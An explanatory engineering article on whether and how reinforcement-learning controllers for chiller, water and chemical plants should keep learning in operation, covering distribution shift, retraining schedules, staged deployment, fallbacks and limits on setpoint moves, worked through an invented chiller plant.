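# Cautious online fine-tuning of offline-trained controllers on live plants

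## What changes when a trained controller keeps learning on the plant

Automatic controllers run chiller plants, water works and chemical units by adjusting valves, pumps and compressors in response to measured temperatures, flows and pressures. Over the last decade, engineers have begun to train some of these controllers by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a decision rule by scoring the results of actions. They usually train on historical records or in a simulator, because a half-trained controller makes mistakes that no plant owner wants on real equipment. Online fine-tuning continues the training after the controller has taken over, using the plant's responses as new data to change the controller's behaviour. This can correct errors that came from the records or the simulator, but it also means that experiments and training errors affect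 a working plant.

### The layers of plant control

Controllers in a plant work in layers that run at different speeds. The fastest layer consists of regulatory loops, each of which holds one measured quantity, such as a water temperature, at a target value called the setpoint. Most loops use a PID controller, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which regulatory loops act within seconds. In this scheme, a supervisory layer above the loops usually runs model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a mathematical model of the plant to compute the best next moves. A further layer recalculates the most economical operating point every few hours or days.

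Buildings have a flatter control hierarchy. In heating and cooling plants, a supervisory layer picks setpoints and operating modes at intervals of minutes to hours, and local loops track them (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026, *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*). In most chiller plants, the supervisory layer is a list of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations.

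Safety shutdown systems stop equipment when a pressure, temperature or flow crosses a hard limit, whatever commands the other controllers send. Engineers normally give them their own sensors and logic so that a fault in the control system cannot disable them. They protect against damage and injury, but not against poor control that stays within the hard limits, such as letting an office reach 26 °C.

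Learned controllers usually sit in the supervisory layer. The best-documented case is in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Their controller, BCOOLER, recommended setpoints and switched equipment on and off. The building management system ran safety checks on each recommendation and could alter it before passing it on. The old rules stayed in place, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that control went back to them whenever BCOOLER had no safe action available. Working in the supervisory layer limits the harm a controller can do, because even if it recommends a bad setpoint within the range engineers allow, the loops below it still handle everything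 that happens within seconds.

Government agencies have since recommended this kind of fallback. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control.

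### An example plant

The numerical examples from here on use one invented chiller plant, which cools water and circulates it through an office building. The learned controller sets only the temperature of that water.

| Quantity (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Learned controller's decision | chilled-water setpoint, every 15 minutes, within 5.0 to 9.0 °C |
| Existing controller | holds 6.0 °C; plant uses 500 kW on average |
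| Hottest room at 6.0 °C | 22.5 °C, with a limit of 24.0 °C |
| Effect of raising the setpoint by 1 °C | saves 10 kW and warms the hottest room by 0.5 °C |
| Dead time | 60 minutes before the warming is visible |
| Day-to-day variation | weather-adjusted daily mean power has a standard deviation of 15 kW |

The constraint margin, the gap between the hottest room's temperature and its limit, is 1.5 °C under the existing controller. Running at 9.0 °C would save 30 kW, or 6%, but use up the whole margin. The controller makes 96 decisions a day, and it chooses three more setpoints before the thermometer shows the effect of the first.

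A saving of 10 kW in 500 is 2% per degree, which is generous. Zhao and colleagues simulated a chilled-water plant for a Brisbane office and found that chiller efficiency improved by roughly 3% per degree, but warmer water has to flow faster to carry the same heat, and the extra pump and fan energy offset the gain. Two common rules for raising the setpoint used slightly more energy than a fixed 6.67 °C, and using the best setpoint for every hour saved only 0.18%. To save 2% per degree, the example plant must have oversized cooling coils and spare pump capacity.

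### The terms of reinforcement learning

The **state** is what the controller can measure when it acts: water and room temperatures, weather, and the load on the building. BCOOLER used 50 such measurements. The **action** is what the controller sets, which is twelve quantities for BCOOLER and a single temperature in the example plant. The **reward** is a score for each step, and for a chiller plant the natural score is the negative of the energy used. This reward doesn't include comfort, so limits on room temperature have to be added as constraints. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the measurements.

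A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The goal of training is a policy that earns a high total reward over a long period, because an action that gives a good reward now can reduce later rewards. Most methods therefore train a **critic**, a second model that predicts the long-run reward of taking a given action in a given state. The critic is also called the Q-function or action-value function. BCOOLER chose actions without a separate policy network. At each step it sampled about 100,000 permitted settings, discarded those for which the model predicted a breach, and normally took the one with the best predicted energy use.

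**Exploration** means taking an action other than the one that currently looks best, to find out what it does. BCOOLER did this on a small share of its steps. To estimate how uncertain a prediction was, it measured the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. It normally scored an action lower when the networks disagreed about it, but scored it higher when exploring.

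**Offline training** involves no exploration on the plant. The training data come from a simulator or from records left by an earlier controller or human operator. Detailed simulators of chemical processes are expensive to build, slow to run and never quite right, so Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) prefer records in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, although records have a different defect.

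### Why an offline-trained policy errs outside its data

The existing controller in the example plant has held 6.0 °C for years. A critic trained on its records can learn very well how power depends on the weather at 6.0 °C, but nothing about 8.0 °C. Luo and colleagues had this problem. They had less than a year of records from a deterministic rule-based controller, many of whose settings never changed, and the models trained on those records often predicted energy use from the state alone. The prediction error of these models looked acceptable, but they were useless for choosing between actions.

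The general name for the problem is distribution shift: the policy, once in control, meets combinations of state and action that were rare or absent in its training data. If the critic's errors there were harmless guesses, too high as often as too low, the damage would be modest. They do not stay harmless, because of the way most critics are trained. The usual training target for the value of an action is

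$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward of the present step, $s'$ the state that follows, $Q(s', a')$ the critic's own estimate for taking action $a'$ there, and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every possible next action, including those that no record contains, and it picks out whichever estimate happens to err upwards.

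To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose that the critic compares nine equally good setpoints, from 5.0 to 9.0 °C in half-degree steps, and that its estimate of the saving at each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The setpoint with the highest estimate will then appear, on average, about 15 kW better than it is. That inflated estimate enters the critic's training target for the preceding step, so the error spreads backwards to the states that lead there. Durkin and colleagues describe the resulting policies as exploiting value that does not exist.

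Several algorithms limit this by keeping the policy close to recorded actions or by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Luo and colleagues avoided the maximum in training by having their model learn from the average power that the plant actually drew over a fixed period after each action. Picking the best of 100,000 candidates can still favour an action that the model overrates by chance, and the penalty for ensemble disagreement makes this less likely. All these remedies share a drawback, because a policy kept near the recorded actions will rarely reveal that 7.5 °C would have been better.

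Data from operation can remove the error itself. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard algorithms rely on new data to correct wrong estimates, which offline training does not provide. Training on a live plant provides it again. If the critic overrates 9.0 °C, the policy selects 9.0 °C, the power meter and room thermometer record the result, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Most of the difficulty of online fine-tuning arises because the plant has to run at 9.0 °C before the estimate is corrected.

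Even records with perfect coverage go out of date. Chillers lose efficiency over months and years as scale and dirt build up on their heat exchangers, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Himmel and colleagues note that design changes and new operating regimes may also mean that old records no longer describe a chemical plant.

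There is some direct evidence that learning in operation helps with such changes. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked with a drinking-water plant fed by a river that freezes in winter and turns muddy in the spring thaw. They trained a model offline to predict future sensor readings, then compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning from live data. The learning copy predicted better, but it did not control the plant, so its errors could not affect the water. BCOOLER did control its plants, and its savings grew during the experiment, to 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Luo and colleagues list more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings as possible reasons. They did not run a frozen version for comparison, so they could not separate the effects of the three.

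### Frozen, periodically replaced or continuously updated

A **frozen policy** keeps the parameters it had when it went live. It can still react to everything it measures, but it cannot change how it reacts. Janjua and colleagues mention stratospheric balloons and fusion plasmas as systems on which developers have used controllers trained in simulation and then frozen.

Under **periodic retraining with replacement**, the policy in control stays fixed for a day, a week or a production run while data accumulate. A new version then trains on the enlarged data set and takes over. BCOOLER retrained daily and took one reading every five minutes, so each cycle added only about 300 samples. Batch processes, which make a product in separate runs, have a natural point for replacement between runs.

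**Continuous updating** changes the policy after every step or every few steps. The predictor at the water plant learned this way, and Janjua and colleagues argue for it because their sensors behave differently from day to day and even within a day. In building cooling, by contrast, a daily batch can be enough.

The dead time is a reason against updating the policy continuously. If the example plant's policy changed after each decision, there would be 96 versions a day, and three newer versions would have taken control before the hottest room showed the effect of any one version's first setpoint. Engineers could not tell which version had caused a warm room. A version that stays in control for a week makes 672 decisions, and engineers can test it before it starts and keep it on file in case they want it back. A copy of the policy can also train continuously in the background, with only an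 occasional snapshot taking control. The plant is affected by how often the policy in control changes, so "update" here means one replacement of that policy.

### A harmful action and a harmful update

Learning on the plant can do damage in two ways that call for different protection.

On a hot afternoon, the hottest room in the example building is already at 23.5 °C with the water at 6.0 °C. The policy raises the water temperature to 8.0 °C, and an hour later the room is at 24.5 °C, half a degree over its limit. If the controller returns to 6.0 °C only after detecting the breach, the dead time keeps the room too warm for at least another hour. This is a harmful action, with a definite time and cause. Protection against harmful actions is applied to each action before it reaches the plant. It can be a narrower range, a cap on the size of each move, or a predictive safety filter, which is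 a separate layer that corrects unsafe actions.

Suppose that a retrained policy settles at 5.0 °C instead of 6.0 °C. This update is harmful because the plant now uses 10 kW more than before, or 240 kWh a day. Checks on single actions will not catch it, since all 96 daily setpoints are within the permitted range and every room stays comfortable. One day's power reading will not reveal it either, because the increase is smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation of 15 kW. The harm is harder to recognise if the policy settles at 8.5 °C. The plant then uses 25 kW less and the update looks like a success, but the constraint margin has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.25 °C, and the first hot week uses it up. An update may also temporarily reduce performance just after fine-tuning begins, or erase good behaviour for conditions missing from recent data.

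The two risks make each other worse. Harmful actions enter the records used to train the next update, and a filter that silently corrects a bad policy's setpoints can hide how bad the policy has become. Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during training, while the policy explores, from safety in deployment, when it has settled. They hold that process plants generally need limits respected at every step in both phases, whereas most constrained methods guarantee only that the finished policy's violations stay low on average. A controller that keeps learning on the plant is in both phases at once.

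They also differ in how much a person can do about them. CISA warns that where AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it recommends points of human intervention where AI changes the control logic. In the example plant, no operator will approve a setpoint every 15 minutes, day and night, but an engineer can review one update a week, check what the updated controller would have done last August, and refuse the update.

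## Deciding whether the controller should learn in operation

A weekly review of updates is worthwhile only if the updates improve the policy. A policy frozen after commissioning carries no risk of harmful updates, and it may already deliver most of the plant's potential saving. Before designing safeguards for the learning, engineers therefore have to choose whether to freeze the policy, retrain it at intervals or update it continuously.

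### When a frozen policy is enough

The main argument for freezing the policy is that its test results stay valid. Engineers can run the policy against last summer's records, check its setpoints at the edges of the range and commission it once, as they would a new PID loop. If the plant performs poorly a year later, they can look for the cause in the equipment, the sensors or the building's use, because the policy hasn't changed since they tested it. Each update makes some of those test results obsolete and makes the policy another possible cause of any problem.

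The savings from learning must also cover the cost of supervising it. Suppose that the example plant's frozen policy holds 7.0 °C on an ordinary day and that 7.5 °C would be better. Switching to 7.5 °C would save another 5 kW, or 43,800 kWh a year. At an assumed price of $0.10 per kWh, that is $84 a week, which may not cover the engineer's time for reviewing a weekly update. On a plant ten times the size, the same change would save $840 a week, and the review would take no longer.

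People usually want a controller to learn because plants drift, but drift makes a frozen policy worse only if it changes which action is best. If fouling raises the example plant's power by 5% at every setpoint, the loss is 25 kW, and no change of setpoint can recover it; someone has to clean the chiller. Fouling that cuts the chiller's capacity can change the best setpoint, because the chiller may no longer be able to hold a water temperature in August that it could hold in May.

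Luo and colleagues describe a sensor error that their controller, BCOOLER, learned to correct. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the supply water came out at 45 °F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, a policy frozen with this correction would send out water 2 °F over the limit. Retraining would fix this only slowly, because BCOOLER retrained on all the data collected so far. If the recalibration came after 60 days, the first day of new readings would make up less than 2% of the data set. Correcting the old readings by hand would be quicker.

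A controller cannot learn to correct every sensor error. If the thermometer in the example building's hottest room reads 0.5 °C low, it will show 23.5 °C when the room is at its 24 °C limit, and neither the reward nor the constraints will reveal the error. BCOOLER could learn its correction because a second thermometer measured the same water.

The amount of data that arrives each day limits how often retraining can be useful. The water plant that Janjua and colleagues studied records 480 sensor values every second, or more than 31 million sets of readings a year, while BCOOLER collected around 10,000 examples a month. A policy can learn less about its own actions than these counts suggest. The example plant could log its power 86,400 times a day, but with a 60-minute dead time those readings would show the results of at most about 24 separate setpoint changes.

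The controller's errors should also do little harm and show up quickly. A warm office cools down soon after the setpoint returns to normal. Janjua and colleagues note that in water treatment, a change in chemical dosing alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but too much of the chemical can degrade the filter over months. A policy that learned from a few days of readings could settle on a dose before its main harm appeared. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) is more optimistic, arguing that water plants suit learning because most of them already have safety layers that block dangerous actions. But those layers guard against immediate danger and would allow a slightly excessive dose.

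Finally, the plant needs a fallback that its operators trust. During the BCOOLER tests, the rule-based controller took over automatically when BCOOLER exceeded a constraint by more than the tolerated amount. The developers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on manually. A plant that has stopped maintaining its old controller has no comparable fallback and should keep the policy frozen, no matter how much the equipment drifts.

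With a fallback in place, weekly or daily retraining is reasonable if engineers can name a change that would alter the best action, such as new cooling coils or a tenant's new server room. Updating the active policy at every step makes sense only where the results of an action appear within a few steps and conditions change too fast for daily retraining to keep up. The example plant meets neither requirement.

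### From shadow mode to learning

Engineers can expand a new policy's authority in stages. It first runs in shadow mode, then advises operators, then controls the plant within narrow limits, and only then begins to learn from its own actions.

Shadow mode is good at revealing faults in the connection between policy and plant. Luo and colleagues found many that it could catch: sensors stuck at one value, limits in different units from the measurements they applied to, and combinations of constraints that left no permitted action. Shadow mode does not show the effect of the policy's own choices, because the plant does not carry them out. Four weeks of shadow mode in the example plant would record 2,688 recommendations, but even if every one were for 7.5 °C, every power reading would still come from operation at 6.0 °C.

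When the policy only recommends actions, an operator decides whether to carry out each one. Google cooled its data centres this way from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The training data is also lopsided. Operators are likely to accept recommendations that resemble what they would have done anyway, so little data is collected where the critic's estimates are most uncertain.

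By August 2018, Google's system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Google had deliberately confined it to a narrower operating range, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge gave up some of the possible savings. A narrower range also slows learning. If the example plant's policy may choose only between 5.5 and 6.5 °C, the hottest room keeps a margin of at least 1.25 °C, but the largest possible saving is 5 kW, a third of the day-to-day variation. Even if the baseline were known precisely and each day were independent, that saving would take 36 days at 6.5 °C to reach twice its standard error.

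Learning should come last because running a frozen policy first gives engineers a baseline for judging later versions. If control and learning begin on the same day, engineers can't tell which of them changed the energy bill. BCOOLER retrained daily throughout its tests, so it had no such baseline. Luo and colleagues had practical reasons for retraining daily. Their old records contained too little variation to train a good policy, and the facility manager expected the controller to match the existing one within a few weeks.

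### Plants where the controller learned

Google's savings grew while its system was in control. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than historical performance at launch and around 30% better nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. They credit the additional data, which implies that Google kept retraining the system, but they don't give a retraining schedule or results for a version that had stopped learning.

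Other things could have raised the figure. The period included a winter, and one of Google's operators praised the system for learning to take advantage of winter conditions. The published curve is also a trailing twelve-month average. If the early averages included months before the system took control, the curve would have kept rising as those months dropped out, even if the policy never changed. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, report that an earlier Google claim, a 40% reduction in cooling energy from the 2016 advisory system, was criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

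BCOOLER grew out of this work, and its developers documented it much more fully. Its energy savings of 9% and 13% come from three-month tests at two sites, where it ran on alternate days with a rule-based controller. Trane had already tuned the rule-based controller, so the savings over an ordinary chiller plant might be larger. The measured savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and BCOOLER had fewer options. A fixed rule, rather than the learned model, determined how many chillers to run.

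A newly trained version of BCOOLER's model went into service only if its predictions passed checks. Luo and colleagues eventually stopped training on the rule-based controller's records, although these were about ten times as plentiful as BCOOLER's own. When the training set included the old records, the model could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total energy use, even though these pumps draw a lot of power. Luo and colleagues suspected that the fixed rules always changed several things together. BCOOLER needed varied operating data, but a few weeks of planned tests on the plant could supply such data for training a policy that then stays frozen.

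The clearest recent example of daily fine-tuning comes from an 80-square-metre open microalgae pond in Almería, Spain. The algae consume carbon dioxide in sunlight, which raises the pH of the water, and the controller injects carbon dioxide to lower it. In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy offline on the records of a PID controller. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, kept it close to what the PID controller had done. They then fine-tuned it once a day on new data from the pond. A daily interval suits the pond because the main disturbance follows the sun.

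Gil and colleagues ran the controller on the pond for eight days in varying weather and judged it robust and reliable. Their main figures come from simulation, in which the accumulated pH error was 8% lower than with PID control and 5% lower than with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Control effort, meaning how much the controller varied the carbon dioxide supply, was 54% lower than with PID. None of these figures separates the effect of the daily updates from that of the initial policy. The plant trial allowed only about seven updates, too few to show whether the policy could adapt to a culture that changes over a season.

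Liu let a learning agent set the dose of a treatment chemical on a small pilot water treatment plant. In five runs it learned to reduce the dose to zero, which was the best choice in winter. Liu also raised the dose from zero to its maximum to see how fast the plant responded. The organic carbon in the filtered water began to rise after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. In one later experiment the agent acted every three minutes, so it made about ten decisions before a dose change began to show an effect and about sixty before the full effect.

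Martha White and Adam White, two members of the research group behind these water studies, co-wrote the prediction study by Janjua and colleagues. Martha White later co-founded RLCore, which sells learning controllers to water utilities. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* covers the launch of its product RLTune at a 2026 trade conference. According to the company, RLTune starts from a year or two of a plant's history and then keeps adapting to new sensor data, while operators can take manual control at any time. RLCore expects to cut one new customer's power bill by 15% or 20%, but this estimate comes from a simulation, and its chief executive said at the time that plant data would take another two months.

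RLCore also took part in a pilot project in the Canadian town of Drayton Valley. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* credits the project with potential reductions of 13% in chemical use and 15% in the water wasted when cleaning filters, but does not explain how the partners measured either. The article says the system "fine-tunes" chemical dosing through the day, which describes changes to the dose that a frozen policy would also make.

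### Plants where it apparently did not

Several recent deployments have reportedly achieved similar savings without any learning on the plant. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooling controller trained on recorded data. Jadhav and Liu cite energy savings of 14–21% from the controller's use in a production data centre. That is more than BCOOLER saved at either of its sites. However, the two systems ran in different plants and against different baselines, so the figures do not show that offline training is better.

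Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its reinforcement learning agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the agents in a purpose-built simulator and handed over the unit in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary reductions of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and of about 5% in power. It also says the agents can adapt to situations outside their training. A frozen policy can do this too if it generalises, and the article describes no training after the simulator stage. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

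The chemical company Evonik so far uses its models only to advise operators at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after Evonik introduced a dashboard with these recommendations in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the fall. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the recommendations to its control systems.

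### How much learning adds to the first policy

| System | Who acts on the plant | Learning on the plant | Basis of the reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres: Gamble and Gao | Controller | Implied, no schedule given | Plant, against past performance |
| BCOOLER: Luo and colleagues | Controller | Daily retraining | Plant, on alternate days |
| Algae pond: Gil and colleagues | Controller | Daily fine-tuning | Simulation, plus an eight-day plant trial |
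| RLTune: WaterWorld | Controller | Continuous, according to the company | Simulation |
| Zhan's data centre: Jadhav and Liu | Controller | None reported | Plant |
| Fadhili: Engineer Live | Controller | None reported | Plant, preliminary |
| Evonik: Chemical Processing | Operators | None reported | Plant, before and after |
| Water-plant predictor: Janjua and colleagues | Existing plant controls and operators | At every step, on replayed records | Prediction error only |

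The size of a saving is weak evidence of whether learning in operation produced it. Large savings are possible even without reinforcement learning. Jadhav and Liu cite a well-documented cost reduction of 17.9% from model predictive control at Google's data centres. To measure what learning adds, engineers have to compare the learning policy with a frozen copy under similar conditions. Luo and colleagues considered such side-by-side tests infeasible in the time they had, because each version would have needed to run through a range of weather. Their three months were already split between two controllers, which left only about 45 days for each.

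Janjua and colleagues did make this comparison, for predictions. They picked short periods from a year of the water plant's records, trained predictors on the first part of each, and replayed the rest in order as if live. A predictor trained on four days of data and frozen did well on the fifth. They also trained predictors on November data and tested them on the first week of December. Both the frozen predictor and the one that kept learning started far from the correct values for water temperature and filter pressure, and only the one that kept learning reached them.

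This is good evidence that a model can go out of date within weeks. It is weaker evidence for updating at every step, because the December comparison did not include a predictor retrained daily, and the frozen predictor's success on the fifth day suggests that daily retraining might have been enough. The December predictions were also for about 1,000 seconds ahead instead of 100, so the age of the training data was not the only difference between the two tests. With a controller, a bad update also changes the plant's behaviour and therefore the data for the next update, an effect that replayed records cannot reproduce.

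Operators who decide to retrain can gather the missing evidence at their own plant by running the original frozen policy one day a week, on a rotating weekday. In the example plant, if retraining really saves an extra 5 kW, that difference would be just over twice its standard error after a year, again treating days as independent. Over that year, the plant would lose about 6,000 kWh of savings, worth roughly $600.

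## Limiting the size and speed of setpoint changes

A newly trained policy may output setpoints that no earlier version did, and engineers cannot check its output in every state beforehand. They can still cap the harm from any one bad setpoint by limiting how far and how fast the setpoint may move. These limits apply to the policy's output, so they hold no matter which version is running or how much the last update changed it.

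### Hard limits and penalties

| Limit | What it restricts | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bounds | the setpoint itself, such as 5.0 to 9.0 °C | Yes |
| Move limit | the change from one decision to the next | Yes |
| Rate limit over a window | the total change over several hours or a day | Yes |
| Minimum time between starts | how soon equipment may switch again | Yes |
| Move penalty | nothing, but each change lowers the reward | No |

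Apart from the move penalty, each of these can be a few lines of code between the policy and the plant. For absolute bounds and a move limit, the code computes

$$u_t = \min\big(\max(a_t,\ u_{t-1}-\Delta,\ u_{\min}),\ u_{t-1}+\Delta,\ u_{\max}\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the setpoint that the policy requests, $u_t$ the one that the plant receives, $\Delta$ the move limit, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ the absolute bounds. Engineers call this clipping. The guarantee covers the command and not its consequences. Luo and colleagues could ensure that BCOOLER's settings always obeyed the constraints on actions. They could not ensure the same for measured temperatures and flows, which also depend on the weather and on the lasting effects of earlier actions.

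BCOOLER limited the size of changes when it generated candidate actions. For each continuous setting, it stepped up or down from the previous value by random amounts between a smallest and a largest allowed step. It drew these amounts on a logarithmic scale, which puts most candidates near the previous value and a few far from it. With steps between 0.1 and 1.6 °C, for example, half of the candidates would lie within 0.4 °C of the previous value, compared with a fifth if the steps were evenly spread. Every change also had to be a whole multiple of a fixed increment, because the equipment could not follow finer adjustments.

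Equipment that switches on and off also needs a limit on how often it switches. BCOOLER's chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. This limit makes a wrong decision harder to undo. Before switching off a chiller, a controller has to predict whether the others can carry the load for the next two hours, whereas BCOOLER's other decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. For this reason, Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to fixed rules.

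A move penalty belongs to the objective that the controller optimises. In model predictive control it goes by the name of move suppression. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) writes it as

$$(u_k - u_{k-1})^\mathsf{T} S_k (u_k - u_{k-1})$$

where $u_k$ is the list of commands at step $k$ and the matrix $S_k$ sets the price of changing them. *HOFLON* (2025) has similar squared terms in the reward for a polymer reactor, with a separate weight for each of its two inputs.

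A large enough expected saving will outweigh any such penalty. Suppose that the example plant's reward is the power saved in kW at each decision, minus a penalty of 20 times the square of the move's size in degrees. A jump from 6.0 to 8.0 °C then incurs a penalty of 80 and gains 20 per decision, so the gains offset the penalty within an hour. Spreading the rise over four decisions gives a higher total reward, but even the best schedule starts with a move of almost 0.9 °C. If the critic overestimates the value of 8.0 °C, the first move will be larger still.

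Choosing the weight is therefore partly guesswork. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) automates the choice for aircraft. Its penalty weight rises when a move exceeds a threshold based on the actuators' rate limits, and falls when moves stay below it. Training only encourages the policy to stay below the threshold, so a single move can still exceed it. If a plant needs a guarantee that no move will exceed a given size, it needs a hard limit, with the penalty added to keep the policy from repeatedly reaching that limit.

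### Calculating a move limit

A move limit should be small enough that the effect of a mistake becomes visible before the mistake has used up the constraint margin. Let $m$ be the part of the margin that engineers are willing to spend on such mistakes, $g$ the gain, meaning the warming of the hottest room per degree of setpoint, and $n$ the number of moves that the controller makes before it can see the effect of the first. Then

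$$\Delta = \frac{m}{g\,n}$$

The example plant has a dead time of 60 minutes and its controller acts every 15, so $n = 4$. With 0.5 °C of margin reserved and a gain of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 / (0.5 × 4) = 0.25 °C per move. Four moves of this size in the wrong direction raise the water temperature by 1.0 °C and eventually warm the hottest room by 0.5 °C. The other 1.0 °C of the plant's normal margin remains for hot weather and crowded rooms.

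The formula should use the largest plausible gain. If each degree of setpoint warms the room by 0.8 °C on the worst afternoons, four moves of 0.25 °C use up 0.8 °C of margin, and the limit on each move should be 0.16 °C. Engineers cannot get this gain from the existing controller's records, so they have to measure it by deliberately changing the setpoint and watching the room temperatures.

The number of moves is also easy to underestimate. If the controller acts just before each new temperature reading arrives, it makes a fifth move before any effect appears in the readings, and the limit drops to 0.2 °C. Many plants also respond gradually, so the first visible effect may be too small to act on. On Liu's pilot water treatment plant, the full effect of a dose change took about six times as long to appear as the first visible effect, so counting moves until the full effect would cut the limit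 to about a sixth.

Acting less often allows larger moves. If the example plant's controller made one decision an hour, the same reserve would permit moves of 1.0 °C. The total change possible in an hour would be the same, but each move would warm the room by 0.5 °C instead of 0.125 °C, making its effect much easier to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The loss from less frequent decisions can be small. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated office used 138 kWh with decisions every 5 minutes and between 137 and 143 kWh with decisions every 15 minutes, depending on how far ahead the controller looked.

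### Slow drift and slow recovery

Small moves can add up to a large change. If a policy outputs 9.0 °C at every decision, the setpoint rises from 6.0 °C to 9.0 °C in twelve moves of 0.25 °C, which takes just under three hours. An hour later the hottest room is at its limit, though every move has followed the rule. A move limit only gives the policy, a margin alarm or an operator time to react.

A rate limit over a longer window slows the climb further. If engineers forbade any setpoint more than 1.0 °C above the lowest of the past 24 hours, the climb to 9.0 °C would take more than two days. But this rule would also block a sensible policy that ran at 6.0 °C every hot afternoon and 8.0 °C every cool night.

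A limit that depends on the state of the plant can be more selective. Bloor and colleagues include such limits in their general statement of the control problem, as a set of permitted inputs for each state. In the example plant, the limit could allow upward moves only while the hottest room is below 23.5 °C. When the room reaches that temperature, up to four moves may still be taking effect, but together they will add no more than 0.5 °C. The room therefore stays within its 24.0 °C limit, provided that the weather and the number of occupants don't change.

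Tight limits also slow down a policy's correct changes. Suppose the water is at 8.0 °C when a large meeting fills the building. Returning to 6.0 °C in moves of 0.25 °C takes an hour and three quarters, and the last move needs another hour to reach the rooms. A single jump to 6.0 °C would take effect in one hour, so the limit could leave the rooms too warm.

The remedy is an asymmetric limit that allows only slow moves towards the constraint but faster moves away from it. If the example plant limits each move to 0.25 °C upwards and 1.0 °C downwards, the water setpoint is back at 6.0 °C after 15 minutes. Downward moves still need a limit, because a sudden drop raises the load on the chillers and may cause another chiller to start. When the existing controller takes over, it should be able to bypass the learned controller's limits. An asymmetric limit is only suitable where one direction is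 clearly safer, which is not the case in every plant. In the algae pond in Almería, for example, the pH can be too high or too low.

Asymmetric limits also bias the average setpoint when a policy's requests are erratic. If a policy alternates between requests for 7.0 and 8.0 °C, the setpoint can rise only from 7.0 to 7.25 °C before the next request returns it to 7.0 °C. The average is then 7.125 °C instead of 7.5 °C, which reduces the savings by almost 4 kW. An engineer who looks only at the average setpoint might conclude that the policy was requesting colder water than it was.

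### What smoother control costs

Recent studies have measured how smoother control affects performance, though mostly in simulation and with penalties instead of hard limits. Yang and colleagues simulated an office with seven fan units, each with four speeds, and measured fluctuation as the sum of the squared changes in fan speed. When they added a penalty proportional to the size of each change, the fluctuation of their own controller fell by 69%, from 6.86 to 2.13, and its energy use barely changed.

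Yang and colleagues argue that smoother control also saves energy by reducing temperature overshoot. But when they applied the same penalty to nine other controllers, all nine fluctuated less but used 3–9% more energy, and eight left occupants less comfortable. Model predictive control had the largest increase, from 156.8 to 171.1 kWh. These are averages over three runs, and some of the smaller increases are within the variation between runs, but average energy use rose for every one of the nine. Engineers should therefore expect smoothing to increase energy use or reduce comfort until they have measured its effect on their own controller.

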